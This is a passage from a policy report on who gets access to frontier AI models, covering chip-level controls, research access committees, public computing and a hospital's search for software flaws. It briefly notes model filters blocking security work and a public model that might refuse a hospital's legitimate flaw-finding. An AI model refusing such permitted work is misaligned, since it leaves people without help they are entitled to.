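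Gomes would put controls on the chips that run models rather than on the weights, and names no level at which release should stop. New AI chips would contain a tamper-proof processor that enforces a few rules. Large training runs would leave a signed record, and the most powerful models would run only as registered copies. Each chip would also have to check in regularly or lose some of its capability. An international body, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would set the rules and investigate suspicious use.

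One advantage of the plan is that chips are much harder to copy than files. But old chips would remain in use for years, and almost all leading chips come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC. Gomes replies that rules for new products can work without covering everything at once. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, allowed years for the change.

The rule about registered copies also removes much of what open weights offer. Anyone could still download a frontier model, but to run it they would need a chip that accepted the registration, so whoever controlled the register could shut them out. Gomes recognises that governments might use such controls for censorship or against commercial rivals. Several parties would therefore have to approve before anyone could switch off a chip. Every action would go into a tamper-evident log, the rules would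 expire unless renewed, and civil society groups could challenge decisions before an independent reviewer.

These limits on a gatekeeper are the most detailed in the three papers, but also the furthest from being put into practice, since they need new chips and a new international agreement.

### Deeper access for researchers

Özcan and colleagues base their proposal for research access on medical databases. UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, give sensitive records to approved scientists who accept security rules. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, rather than the scientists who collected the data, decide who may use the records in dbGaP. An independent committee could likewise decide who studies Claude.

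Some researchers would need to examine a model's internal activity, but Özcan and colleagues suggest that those who only need to run experiments work in a sandbox, where they can use the model without getting its weights. That greatly reduces the risk of theft. With this access, outsiders could have repeated Anthropic's tests on Fable 5 in June while the public service was switched off, if the government's order had exempted them.

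One obstacle is paying for the machines and the staff who watch over them. Another is that the developer may pick sympathetic researchers. The company invited METR and the other evaluators who work inside Anthropic. A committee that could make the developer admit other researchers would solve the second problem, but a developer is unlikely to accept one unless a law or a large customer requires it.

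### Public computing power, or a share for everyone

A government could own the machines, the model or both, but few governments could train a frontier model. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else.

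A smaller country could still run open models on a shared public service. Switzerland has gone further and trained its own model, though not one that competes with the strongest models. Gomes argues that governments that restrict models should also subsidise access to monitored machines, so that users have less reason to go elsewhere.

A public service may itself become a gatekeeper. A ministry could turn away an opposition newspaper as easily as Anthropic could turn away a security researcher. The safeguards that Gomes proposes for chips would suit a public computing centre too. Having both public and private providers would also help, because a user rejected by one could still go to the other.

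Sam Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 that everyone might one day get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. This "universal basic compute" would limit a company's power to decide how much AI each person gets.

At present, each person's share would be tiny. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, judging by its third quarter. Divided among eight billion people, that is $5 a year each. If checking a program for flaws costs $18.40, as in the earlier estimate for GLM-5.2, one person would have to save for almost four years to pay for one check. But a hospital's 500 employees could pool their shares and pay for about 135 checks a year.

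Guaranteeing people a share of computing power doesn't determine what they may do with it. If the model's filters block security work, they will block it however much computing power the user owns. Poor people might also sell their shares to the companies that already have the most. The nearest thing to Altman's idea in 2026 was Google's free access to Gemini 4 Carbon for scientists, but Google chose who got access and when it would end.

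### A hospital looks for flaws

Suppose a public hospital in a poor country has a two-person security team that wants to find flaws in the hospital's software before a ransomware gang does. The hospital can't afford an AI server, and no data centre in the country rents out suitable chips.

The team can already get some help without anyone's approval by paying a foreign host to run GLM-5.2. They would be sending program code rather than patient records, so using a foreign machine is less worrying than it would be for the medical laboratory. But a stronger model might find flaws that GLM-5.2 misses.

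Published criteria would give them a fair chance of getting access. They would fail the test Anthropic applied to most Glasswing partners, because an attack on their software would not affect 100 million people. But a rule that admitted any hospital with basic security would let them in, and their health ministry could vouch for them. If the developer refused, it would have to tell them what to fix. Even if they got access, another American order against foreign users could cut them off overnight.

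If early users got a fixed head start, the team would have to wait for access, but they would benefit when those users fixed widely used software such as Windows. Probably nobody on the early list would check a records system that a local company had written for this hospital. The public model might also refuse to do the work once it was released.

Mandatory testing could help them by keeping a dangerous model from the gang. But it could also take away the open model they rely on, particularly if American hosts had to remove it.

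Researchers with special access could help the hospital without knowing it exists. Many clinics in poor countries use OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. If a university used a restricted model to find a flaw in OpenMRS, one fix would protect every clinic that installed it.

It may be best to give the hospital the model's results rather than the model itself. A public agency could run a strong model on the hospital's software and send back a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The agency would need proof that the hospital used the software, because otherwise a gang could request the same list. This arrangement is close to what Weinberg proposed for nuclear power.

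The June executive order told the US Treasury to set up something similar, a clearinghouse that coordinates finding flaws and distributing repairs. It is meant to work with operators of American critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals. For poorer countries, Gomes suggests pilot projects in national health systems, and wants existing regional organisations such as the African Union to check that the chips follow the rules. Such an organisation could also run the scanning service. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 all year costs about $560,000, or $2,800 per hospital if 200 hospitals share the cost.

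The agency would have to decide whose software to check first, so it too would need to publish its criteria and allow appeals. If it neglected the hospital anyway, the two-person team could still pay a host to run an open model, unless every host had stopped offering one.
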